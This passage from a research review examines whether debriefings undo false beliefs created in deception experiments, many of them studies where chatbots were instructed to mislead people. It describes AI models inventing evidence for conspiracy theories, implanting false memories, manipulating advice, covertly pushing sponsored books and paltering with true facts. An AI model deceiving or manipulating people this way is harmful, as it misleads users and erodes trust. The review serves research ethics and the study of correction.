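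Others had non-believed memories. After the second debriefing, between 18% and 25% of participants, depending on the story, said they remembered it but did not believe it. Clark and colleagues give the example of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as an infant. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack. They also cite a survey in which nearly a quarter of 1,593 undergraduates reported remembering something they didn't believe had happened, most often because someone had told them it hadn't.

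A debriefing can leave such memories behind because being told that an event never happened doesn't remove the images, sounds and feelings in a memory of it. The belief that it happened is a judgement, which people can revise as soon as a credible person gives them a reason. Non-believed memories show that a memory doesn't always collapse once the belief has gone, contrary to what one theory predicts by holding that memory depends on belief.

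In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested a debriefing on childhood memories. Using details from a relative, usually the participant's mother, they told 123 people about three real events and an invented one, getting lost on a shopping trip at age five. In two video interviews, the researchers encouraged participants to recall more. By the end, 13.8% said they remembered getting lost, and a further 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

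The interviewer then explained, slowly and sympathetically, that the research team had invented the event, and taught participants how memories become distorted. Immediately afterwards, 6.8% believed the event had happened. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey believed it had.

The 52% excludes people who said they remembered the event, because the researchers had not asked them separately about belief, while the later figures include everyone who believed it. If those who remembered the event also believed in it, belief fell from about two thirds to 6.8%, a larger drop than the published figures show. The percentage rose over the next three days only because fewer people answered the second time; eight people reported the belief each time.

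Memory faded more slowly, from 13.8% before the debriefing to 11% just after it and 6% three days later. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event after the debriefing, nine no longer believed in it. By the follow-up, only two people both remembered and believed it. They seemed to be thinking of a different occasion when they got lost, which may have really happened, since their parents could have forgotten it.

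Some of the belief originally reported may have been politeness. In the follow-up, 17% of respondents said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. Three days is also a short delay. Greene and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered a false childhood event after a year, despite a full debriefing.

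Non-believed memories are less worrying than false beliefs, but they could become a problem if people later forget why they stopped believing them.

### Does the false claim come back?

The sleeper effect depends on this kind of forgetting. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined earlier experiments in which people received a persuasive message and a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source. They became more persuaded over time when both the message and the reason had made a strong initial impression. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they received the message before the reason to discount it.

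This is close to what happens when an AI argues with someone for several minutes and a researcher then reveals that the AI was misleading them. The theory is most worrying for a standard debriefing, which tells Dana that the AI had instructions to mislead her. That gives her a reason to distrust the source, but she may remember the argument about radiation long after she has forgotten who made it. A specific debriefing also gives her facts about microwave ovens, which should remain useful even if she forgets the AI.

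The three follow-up studies found no sleeper effect, but none measured belief both immediately after the debriefing and again months later, which would be the direct test. Greene and Murphy found no delayed rise in intentions after a week, but they could not check for one in belief because they had no belief rating from just after the debriefing. Belief in the shopping-centre event did not grow over three days. Six months after the referendum, people who had read the poster story were less likely to report remembering it than people who hadn't. A large sleeper effect after a detailed debriefing therefore seems unlikely.

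More recent evidence for a sleeper effect involves a much weaker reason for doubt. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, reports five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues in China. Readers at first doubted health headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!", but their belief rose over the next two weeks (54 days in one experiment). In one experiment, it rose even when the researchers reminded people of the sensational wording. But the claims were true, and nobody had told readers they were false. The experiments show that a vague suspicion can wear off, which is more of a concern for vague debriefings than for specific ones.

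### How quickly fact-checks fade

A correction can also fade without a sleeper effect if people drift back towards their earlier beliefs. Psychologists call this belief regression, and recent research on fact-checks has found a lot of it.

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, ran two preregistered experiments with 6,983 people. Fact-checks of political claims, such as the claim that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police, changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect disappeared within two weeks. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days. Reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate sustained it for up to two weeks.

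In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of corrections faded more slowly. They showed Americans false headlines, corrected them, and measured belief immediately and again after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people). Belief in the corrected headlines rose after both delays, but even after a month it remained lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines.

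How long a correction lasted depended on its format. Some corrections repeated the false detail with a label saying it was false, some gave only the true detail, and some did both. Immediately afterwards, labelling the false detail worked as well as doing both. After a month, it worked no better than giving only the true detail, and the combined corrections were clearly the most effective. Participants also looked at the combined corrections for 16 seconds instead of 8, which may account for some of the advantage. Still, the result supports debriefings that name the false claim and say what is true.

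Researchers disagree about what makes corrections fade. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) links the fading to forgetting the correction. Wahlheim and colleagues found the same pattern. Belief in a headline stayed low when people were certain that it had been corrected, and returned roughly to its starting level when they had lost that certainty. However, participants rated each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they remembered a correction, so someone who had called a headline accurate might have been reluctant to say that the researchers had corrected it.

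Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of work by Chae and colleagues, suggests instead that people may still know the correction but not have it "top of mind" when they need it. The success of the reminders supports this, because asking people to think about accuracy would not help much if they had forgotten the correction. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same process, in which a correction first becomes harder to recall and is later forgotten.

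A more memorable correction may have a larger initial effect but fade no more slowly. *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks* (Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed people for one or four weeks. Engaging with a graph made fact-checks more effective in the long term but did not reduce belief regression, the drift back toward the original belief after a correction.

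Other reports sound more optimistic. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), from a Spanish fact-checking organisation, cites 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the effects of fact-checks lasted more than two weeks. *Sustaining exposure to fact checks* cites work by the same researchers, Porter and Wood, as part of the evidence that most effects shrink considerably within a few weeks. Both can be right, since an effect can shrink by half and still be detectable.

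### Why some debriefings work and others fail

The clearest failure of debriefing appeared within minutes, and some of the best results came after days or months, so corrections fading over time does not explain why the studies disagree.

| Study | Debriefing | Compared with | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues, vaccines | Standard | People who saw harmless content | Minutes | Hesitancy still 8.4 points higher |
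| Greene and colleagues, 2024 | Specific, in a live interview | The same people beforehand | Three days | 8% still believed |
| Greene and Murphy | Specific, in writing | Fake stories new to the same people | One week | Less belief, more false memories |
| Greenspan and Loftus | Enhanced, naming one of two false details | People who never saw the false details | About eight days | Effect gone for the named detail only |
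| Murphy and colleagues | Specific, in writing | New recruits | Six months | Fewer false memories |

The type of debriefing best fits the pattern in the table. Little of a false claim's effect remained when researchers named the claim, but much of it remained when they did not. The studies differ in other ways, so the table alone can't prove that naming the claim made the difference, but Greenspan and Loftus varied whether they named the claim within the same debriefing.

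Detailed debriefings still seemed to work for vaccines and abortion, which are as contentious as anything in the American experiments, so the topic explains less than one might expect. But few of the Irish participants believed the stories in the first place. Before the debriefing, fewer than 10% of Greene and Murphy's participants rated the chilli, coffee or vaccine story above 50 for truth. About 28% did so for the contact-tracing story, which was also the hardest to retract. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well debriefing works when most participants believe the story.

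Studies also use different baselines to judge whether debriefing works. Greene and colleagues showed that belief fell sharply from its level before the debriefing. Clayton and colleagues set a harder test by comparing debriefed participants with a control group that was never exposed.

Fact-checks may fade faster than debriefings because people are more likely to hear the false claim again afterwards. Politicians and their opponents keep repeating claims about policing or Medicare, so someone who has read a fact-check may meet the false version within days. Nobody outside the study was repeating the story about Irish programmers and Cambridge Analytica. An invented claim may therefore be safer to use than a popular myth, even if believing the myth does less harm. Dana's claim about microwave ovens is a real rumour, and she could easily hear it again from a colleague.

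For claims like hers, researchers could send a second correction about a week later, when the first may be starting to fade. Chae and colleagues' work suggests that even a short reminder could help, and Wahlheim and colleagues' results suggest that it should repeat both the false claim and the truth. None of the three follow-up studies tested such a reminder. Many recruitment platforms let researchers message participants without learning their names, so researchers could easily send a reminder to a random half and then ask everyone a month later what they believe.

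## What happens when the false belief came from an AI?

Knowing that an AI wrote a misleading text does not seem to protect people from it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. The experiments used one-sided articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the arguments, but some participants saw a human author's name at the top. The articles influenced people's reasoning under either byline, and the size of the influence did not differ significantly between the two.

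For a debriefing, it matters more that an AI can write something different for each participant. In each of those experiments, everyone who saw the misleading article read the same one, so researchers could prepare a single correction in advance. After a chat like Dana's, each participant needs a different correction.

### Into a conspiracy theory and out again

The best evidence on correcting such conversations comes from the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues. (Other writers may cite these experiments under the title of an earlier version of the paper.) Each chat opened with the participant's description of the theory they were unsure about. Participants could send up to ten messages but averaged four or five, and a typical chat in the first two experiments took five to six minutes.

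In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o retrained to refuse almost no requests. Average belief started near 55 on the 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people the model argued out of a theory, but in only 7% of those it argued into one. The correction lowered average belief among people argued into a theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started.

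The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and 814 people. The safeguards made little difference, since the model still tried to promote the theory in 97% of the chats where it had instructions to do so. Belief rose by 11.9 points, the correction lowered it by 15.4, and it finished 3.2 below the starting level. (The figures don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first one for participants' starting beliefs.)

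Belief can finish below the baseline after a correction even if the misleading chat still has some effect. The correction took away false evidence and also supplied arguments against the theory, which can lower belief by themselves. People who heard only the case against a theory ended 12.1 points below their baseline in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended 5.8 and 3.2 points below. Part of that gap may be a lingering effect of the misleading chat.

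The gap could also come from differences between the two kinds of conversation. The correcting model focused on particular false claims, while the model arguing against a theory could use any argument and was allowed to invent evidence. Which explanation is right would matter most later on, because if some of the misleading chat's effect remains, a sleeper effect could later raise belief back above the baseline.

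### A correction written from the transcript

Participants in the misled group first read a standard debriefing notice that some of the AI's evidence might be invented, and they also had to affirm that their chat had probably contained false claims. They then began a second chat with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. This copy was given the whole first conversation and the persuading model's hidden instructions, and told to rebut each false claim. Participants rated the theory again only after both stages, so the experiments can't show how much each one contributed.

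Researchers could hardly have written the second stage by hand. When they grouped the descriptions from all four experiments, they found 18 recurring topics, such as the moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but about 47% of the descriptions fitted none of them. Even two people with the same theory could have heard different invented evidence. The automated fact-check of the first three experiments covered 95,707 claims, and a team would have had to write each rebuttal while the participant waited.

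Researchers' instructions to an AI also don't reliably predict what it tells participants. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Chats in which it tried to | Claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
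| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory or refused, so its participants believed the theory less after the chat. They still had to affirm that they had probably seen false claims. Since GPT-5.2 made so few false claims, the statement must have been wrong for many of them. A fixed notice can misinform participants whenever the AI doesn't follow its instructions. Researchers could avoid this by checking the transcript before choosing which notice to show.

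The table also shows that the model that made the most false claims didn't raise belief the most. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro did, though a much smaller share of its claims were false. Rebutting all of its false claims would still leave more than half of its argument unanswered, and misleading arguments made of true statements need a different kind of correction.

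### When the correcting model makes mistakes

A model that writes a correction from the transcript may miss a false claim. People will probably keep believing that claim, just as students kept believing in the red jacket when Greenspan and Loftus told them only about the camera. The omission could even make the claim more credible. If Dana knows that the second AI's job is to rebut everything false in her chat, and it never mentions the Swiss laboratory, she could reasonably conclude that the laboratory exists.

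The model might also reject a true claim, such as the warning about metal in the oven, or rebut a false one with made-up evidence. The second experiment gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. When the standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, its chats contained about 13 checkable claims each, and 4.5% of its claims were rated false in the fact-check. Corrections of the same length and accuracy would contain, on average, a little more than one false claim for every two participants. The correcting model may have done better because its task was to remove falsehoods rather than win an argument, but it was the same version of GPT-4o.

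When GPT-4o does both the persuading and the correcting, it may state something false that it learned in training and then fail to flag it. In the fourth experiment, the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o corrected the chats of all four newer models, which could have mentioned events too recent to be in its training data. The chats also typically contained 10 to 20 checkable claims for the AI's side, so a participant who had talked to Gemini 3 Pro might have needed a dozen or more corrections.

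The third belief rating would not reveal most of these errors, since it covered only the theory as a whole. A participant could give up the theory and still believe an invented document was real, or leave the experiment doubting something true.

In a few cases the theory was not clearly false. The fact-check classed 91% of participants' theories as false and 2% as true, which leaves 7% in between. One of the 18 recurring topics was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which experts still disagree about. For someone who chose that topic, a belief well below the starting level could mean the correction lowered it too far.

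Researchers could make the correcting model's job easier by having the persuading model keep a record of what it invents. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, did something similar for manipulative tactics such as flattery. They wanted a chat window that would warn people about each manipulative message from an AI. Detecting the tactics from the text alone proved unreliable. Two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. So the researchers had the manipulative model choose its tactic before writing each message, and they based the warnings on that plan.

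A model used to persuade participants could likewise list each expert, document or statistic it makes up. The list would not include unintended errors, so researchers would still need to check the model's claims against live sources. Costello and colleagues already ran such a check to analyse the chats. They could instead run it before participants receive the correction, have a person read a sample of the corrections, and message participants if a correction contained a serious error.

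### Did people give up only what was false?

In the first three experiments, only participants the AI was meant to mislead received the correction, but the AI had also given false evidence to some of the others. In the first experiment, the fact-check rated 11.8% of the AI's claims against conspiracy theories as false, or one or two per chat. Holding a true belief for an invented reason is less harmful than holding a false one, but the researchers still owed these participants a correction.

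The fourth experiment gave the correction to both groups, which also tested how it worked. The correction reversed the rise in belief in the misled group and preserved the fall in belief among people the AI had argued out of a theory. If people had simply rejected everything the AI had said after learning that it may have deceived them, the second group would have drifted back towards the theory.

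This result is encouraging, but the same pattern would appear if the correcting model argued against conspiracy theories in every chat, whatever the transcript contained, or if participants gave whichever answer the second AI seemed to support. To test whether participants were separating good evidence from bad, researchers would need cases in which an accurate correction should raise belief, for example after an AI has argued someone out of a theory that is true.

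None of the four experiments retested participants days or weeks later, so they show only that the correction worked at first. They also had no group that the AI misled and nobody corrected, which would show how far belief falls when people simply have a few more minutes to think. Extra time to think could account for some of the 19.2-point drop, but probably not all of it, because it would be expected to return belief to its starting level at most, and the average fell below that level.

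A false-memory experiment gives some idea of what happens to people who receive no correction. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then answered 25 questions from a chatbot introduced as a police AI. Five questions contained a false assumption, such as that the robbers had arrived by car. When participants accepted a false assumption, the chatbot told them they were right and added details of its own. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, but the chatbot said this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

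Shortly after the interview, participants in this group accepted 36.4% of the false details, compared with 10.8% in a control group that had no interview. A week later, the interviewed group accepted 36.8%. The methods section doesn't mention a debriefing, and giving one before the second test would have defeated that test's purpose.

Over the week, the chatbot's effect on false memories shrank from 25.6 percentage points above the control group to 16.4. Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories held steady, which is true of the chatbot group alone, but the control group's rate rose to 20.4%, perhaps because the first test had mentioned the false details. The effect was still large after a week, which suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on time to correct false memories.

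*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment by the same laboratory with 180 people, in which chatbots slipped false details into a conversation about an article. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the chatbots created false memories and made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. The experiment focused on immediate recall, so it doesn't show how long either effect lasts. The loss of confidence is another reason for a debriefing to confirm the true details as well as correct the false ones.

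### Trust in AI, before and after people learn the truth

The first experiment by Costello and colleagues showed that people can come to trust AI more after an AI misleads them. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, but the difference between its two groups could have been due to chance. Participants in the first experiment also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it gave them more new information.

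The chats also changed how inclined people were to believe other conspiracy theories, as measured by a short questionnaire about conspiracies in general. This inclination rose among people who had heard the case for one theory and fell among those who had heard the case against one. The finding was exploratory. As with trust, the researchers do not report ratings of general conspiracy belief from after the correction.

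A correction aimed at one theory might miss these wider effects. Someone can learn that aircraft trails are only condensation and still keep a new suspicion that governments hide things. Extra trust in AI could also matter, since people who trusted AI more at the outset changed their minds more in either direction. That is only a correlation, but if trust makes people easier to persuade, a misleading chat could leave them more open to the next one.

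Smith and colleagues did measure trust after a disclosure. Their 488 participants asked an AI for advice, for example about managing money. The AI followed hidden instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks. Belief in the view the AI was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among participants using an ordinary chat window, and by 3.3 among those who received warnings during the chat. Everyone then read a partial debriefing that revealed the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden aim, and rated the advice again.

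After the disclosure, both groups thought less of the advice. But people who had chatted without warnings still rated it more favourably than people who had seen warnings, even though both groups now knew what the AI had been trying to do. Taking the advice at face value for several minutes seems to have left an impression that the disclosure did not fully remove. This is not quite a residual effect, because the comparison group had also talked to the manipulative AI.

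Participants in both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less after the debriefing than before the chat. They were less likely to think that assistants give competent advice or are honest about their aims, and less comfortable acting on their advice without checking it. Smith and colleagues attribute this to exposure to a manipulative AI. However, they measured trust only before the chat and after the debriefing, so the debriefing may have caused the fall. That would fit the results of Costello and colleagues, who found that trust rose after a misleading chat, before researchers disclosed the deception.

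It is hard to say whether the researchers should try to reverse this loss of trust. It probably helps a participant who starts checking an AI's financial advice, but it harms one who stops using a reliable medical assistant because a research team instructed a different AI to mislead them. A debriefing could at least explain that the AI misled participants because the researchers instructed it to.

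Smith and colleagues did not ask about the belief itself again after the debriefing, so they can't show what happened to the 15-point shift. Participants could have decided the advice was biased and still believed that high-risk investments are sensible.

### Who should deliver the correction?

Costello and colleagues used a new AI to correct the first one. An experiment on friendly chatbots suggests that the source of a correction has little effect on belief but much more on trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite dishes before making a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants then received a "truth sandwich" correction (fact, myth, fact) from a webpage, from Drew, or from Dr. Kerry, a chatbot that posed as an expert.

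Belief in the false claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three messengers. Each group had 40 or fewer people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also had no uncorrected group for comparison. At the end, everyone received a second, fuller correction that identified the inaccurate statements, and they could ask the researchers questions. Sen and Lee wanted to ensure that nobody left with a false belief, but they report no belief rating after this final step.

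Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and at about 4.8 when the webpage or Dr. Kerry corrected it. Sen and Lee recommend self-correction to chatbot designers, which makes sense for ordinary errors.

If the AI corrects its own false claim in a debriefing, it could create a new misconception. The researchers had planned both Drew's error and its correction, yet participants took the correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", though Drew had not done so. If the AI that misled Dana came back to apologise, she might give up her belief about microwave ovens but leave with undeserved respect for the chatbot. A different messenger avoids this if it also explains why the first AI made the false claim.

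### Choosing again

Unlike the other studies, which relied on what participants said, a study of shopping measured their behavior after a disclosure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to use either a search engine or a chatbot to pick a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to push these books, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and chose again after a debriefing that told them which books were sponsored.

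Before the debriefing, 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept their book. Afterwards, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell by 1.2 points in the search-engine group, which could have been chance. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

The drop of 5 points is larger than it looks, because only about a third of participants had kept their book before the drop. About one in seven of them therefore changed their minds. The average also includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider. In the group where 61.2% had chosen a sponsored book, the drop among those people would be about 8 points if they accounted for all the switching.

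Choosing whether to give up a book for a dollar is a real decision, so it is probably a better guide to what people want than a rating. But it can't show whether the debriefing undid the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot steered a reader from a detective novel to a sponsored romance, the reader might prefer the romance to a dollar and still wish they had the detective novel. The study would count this as a choice that survived the debriefing. Letting people choose again from the catalogue would have been a better test.

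In one version, the researchers warned participants at the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and the chat labelled each of these "Sponsored". The share keeping their book still fell by 5.0 points after the debriefing, about the same as without the warning. Warning people that an AI will try to influence them therefore doesn't seem to replace debriefing them afterwards.

### When researchers know every false claim in advance

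Some experiments with AI text use a fixed set of claims, which makes a specific debriefing easy to write, but researchers have not always written one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged 20 statements, such as news headlines, with help from an AI. The AI sometimes labelled true statements false or false ones true, and for some participants it added a convincing explanation. At the end, participants saw a notice that read, "Some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive," but did not identify which feedback.

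The headlines came from a set of only 28, each with a prepared explanation, so the researchers could have listed the deceptive explanations. The list would also have needed to cover true headlines, because the AI misled participants more about those. In the researchers' analysis, a wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and an explanation added 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Participants who took the notice seriously might have become more doubtful of everything they had read, including the true headlines that the AI had already persuaded them to reject. Danry and colleagues do not describe checking participants' beliefs after the notice.

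The debriefing in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* was more thorough. These experiments used 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and participants discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The consent form disclosed that the study required some deception. Afterwards, participants learned that their advisor was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong, and they received a list of every question with its correct answer. The list did not address the AI's arguments. Participants last rated the AI before the debriefing, so the researchers could not tell whether the debriefing changed anyone's mind.

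The third experiment nevertheless suggests that corrections given during a study can help people resist later false claims. A random half of the participants saw the correct answer after each discussion. Those with a consistently wrong AI had therefore seen it proved wrong four times before it tried to talk them out of an answer that they had confidently got right. It succeeded with 21% of them, compared with 48% of those who had not seen the correct answers.

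In the first experiment, where all participants saw the correct answers, they noticed that the AI was often wrong but could not tell why. They thought the AI was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A debriefing that lists the correct answers without disclosing the instructions would leave participants unsure which was true.

Spearing and colleagues compared corrected participants with a control group that never saw the misleading text, which none of the other AI experiments here did. In their second experiment, with 620 people, ChatGPT supplied seven misleading arguments for trickle-down economics that included invented experts and statistics. The control group read only a few neutral sentences about economics. Some of the people who saw the misleading arguments then read a 77-word correction. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments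 misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it outlined the main criticisms of the theory.

The correction helped, but these participants still agreed with the theory more than the control group did. The correction did not address each of the seven arguments, so a reader could easily have kept believing that a particular professor and his conference were real. Another group received the same correction but also read a longer passage before the article, warning that AI tools can invent experts, quotations and statistics. The researchers could not detect any influence from the article in this group.

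The combination may have left a small residual effect. Spearing and colleagues write that it eliminated the influence entirely, but their analysis found only weak evidence that this group matched the control group. The warning had no significant effect on reasoning when people read it without the correction, even though it lowered their trust in AI. The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which the researchers tested in their first experiment, had no significant effect either. People apparently need to know what was wrong with the arguments as well as why the source is unreliable.

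A study that depends on deception usually can't give such a warning beforehand. It could include the same information in the debriefing, much as Costello and colleagues put a notice about fabricated evidence before their rebuttals, but nobody has tested whether the warning adds as much after the false claims. Spearing and colleagues fully debriefed their participants at the end but did not measure agreement with the theory again, so it is unknown whether the debriefing removed the influence that remained after the 77-word correction.

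## How can AI text that misleads with true statements be corrected?

A specific debriefing works by naming false claims, so it has none to name if an AI misled participants using only true statements. Misleading someone this way is called paltering. For example, a person selling a used car might truthfully say that it has started every morning this week and hope the buyer won't ask about last week. The buyer wrongly infers that the car is reliable, but the seller has made no false statement to retract.

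### An AI told not to lie

Costello and colleagues came close to testing paltering in their third conspiracy-theory experiment, with 818 people. They used the standard GPT-4o again but told it to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence". When it argued for a theory, belief rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, which had no such rule. Its claims averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy in the automated fact-check, up from 77 in the second.

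The average understates how persuasive the model was when it followed its instructions. In about 15% of the chats, the model either didn't try to promote the theory or started to and then argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those chats, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the others.

It is harder to say how much of that rise came from true statements. Costello and colleagues think the model stressed suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false. In an exploratory analysis, belief still rose by 8.2 points in the third experiment among the quarter of chats whose claims were most accurate on average. But a chat can be accurate on average and still contain a persuasive falsehood, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to more or less accurate chats.

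Participants then went through a correction designed for lies. They had to confirm that some of the AI's statements were false, and the correcting model was told to "thoroughly address all of the incorrect points", but some chats may have contained none. The main text gives no figure for belief after this correction, though Costello and colleagues describe "sizable reductions after the debrief" in the caption to a supplementary graph. Even a large reduction wouldn't show that the model had corrected the paltering, because the model could have lowered belief with new arguments against the theory. A participant might give up the theory and still misunderstand what a real government document proves.

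### Retracting something that nobody said

Research on news stories suggests that implied falsehoods can be harder to correct than stated ones. The best-known experiments are in Rich and Zaragoza's *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016). Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes the first, in which 357 students read 13 short messages about a jewellery theft. One version said that the owners' son might have taken the jewellery. Another instead mentioned his recent gambling debts. About half of the students also read a correction saying that he had been away on business and could not have done it. After a 20-minute filler task, the students answered nine questions that required inference, such as how the thief got into a locked drawer.

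Students who read no correction relied on the son's guilt about equally often in both versions of the story. The correction reduced this reliance in both, but it was "much less effective" when the story had only implied his guilt. The gap remained in a second experiment, where the correction also pointed to a different culprit. In a third experiment, students who had read the implied version were no more likely to disbelieve the correction than those who had read the other version.

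Rich and Zaragoza suspect that students who had to work out the son's guilt formed a more detailed picture of the crime. This fits Davies's finding about explanations that people think up themselves and Johar and Roggeveen's finding about claims that advertisements only imply.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, used the same theft story. Among 288 students who had read a correction and could recall it, those who had read the implied version rated the son as guiltier. The correlation was small (0.18), and the difference on a second measure of belief could have been due to chance. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Some misinformation is more easily countered*, found the effect in a story about a warehouse fire but not in one about a van crash. They had only 115 participants in eight groups, one with as few as 11.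 Connor Desai's doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2018), includes the same experiment and adds another with a third story. It reports no evidence in any of the three stories that implied misinformation is harder to correct, so even the result for the fire seems to depend on the analysis.

The crash story is useful to anyone writing a debriefing, because its correction worked so well. Participants had read that the driver was drunk, or something that implied it, and then learned that a test had found no alcohol in his system. Afterwards, they hardly ever blamed drink, whichever version they had read. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that the test result ruled out the conclusion itself. By contrast, the son in the theft story could have been away on business and still have given someone the keys. (Their explanation works less well for the fire,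 since paint that was never in the building can't have burned there.)

Reynolds found that people notice such loopholes. When asked to describe how the son could have been involved, 89 of the 288 students reconciled his guilt with his absence, for example by suggesting that he could have sent friends to do it. However, these students did not rate him as guiltier than the others did, so people can notice a loophole without believing it. A stronger alibi, with several sources and video footage, did not significantly narrow the gap between the two versions. This is unsurprising if students were wondering about accomplices, because footage of the son in another town does not rule out that his friends did it.

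A correction can also miss conclusions that people draw from a stated falsehood. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 Americans read a news article about a fictional fraud, then showed half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced what readers had inferred about the character of the article's subject. A second experiment with 429 Dutch participants found the same pattern with several formats of correction. The researchers point out that correcting the evidence often doesn't logically address what people inferred from it. This problem is worse with paltering, because the evidence is true and only the inference needs correcting.

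### When readers already have the missing fact

Studies of misleading headlines, a common form of paltering, show what happens when readers also see the fact that the headline leaves out. In experiments reported in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014), students read articles, some with headlines that stressed a minor point. One article reported a slight recent rise in burglaries and a larger long-term fall, and its headline was either "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" or "Number of Burglaries Going Up". According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, the 51 students in the first experiment scored 58% on a quiz after matching headlines and 46% after misleading ones.

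Students remembered less of factual articles when the headlines were misleading, but they still drew sound conclusions from them. A New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) explains that the misdirection was blatant enough for readers to notice and allow for it. Misleading headlines on opinion pieces did not affect memory, but they did impair readers' conclusions.

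This is encouraging for debriefings because it suggests that people can reason well about a selective account once they have the missing fact and see how the selection misled them. But an AI's argument for a conspiracy theory is more like an opinion piece than a crime report, and its readers don't have the rest of the article in front of them.

### Three debriefings for one answer

Suppose a study asks whether an AI can mislead people about medicines without lying. A participant asks about Kelvatrine, an invented drug, and the AI replies:

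> Researchers tested Kelvatrine on people with frequent migraines. After three months, 70% of those who took it were having fewer attacks. None of them had a serious side effect. Doctors in 12 countries now prescribe it.

Every sentence in this example is true. In the trial, 200 people received Kelvatrine and another 200 received a dummy pill, and 69% of those given the dummy pill also had fewer attacks. Doctors in 12 countries do prescribe the drug, but for high blood pressure. The participant concludes that Kelvatrine prevents migraines, but the trial gives no good reason to believe this, because a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

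A standard debriefing might read:

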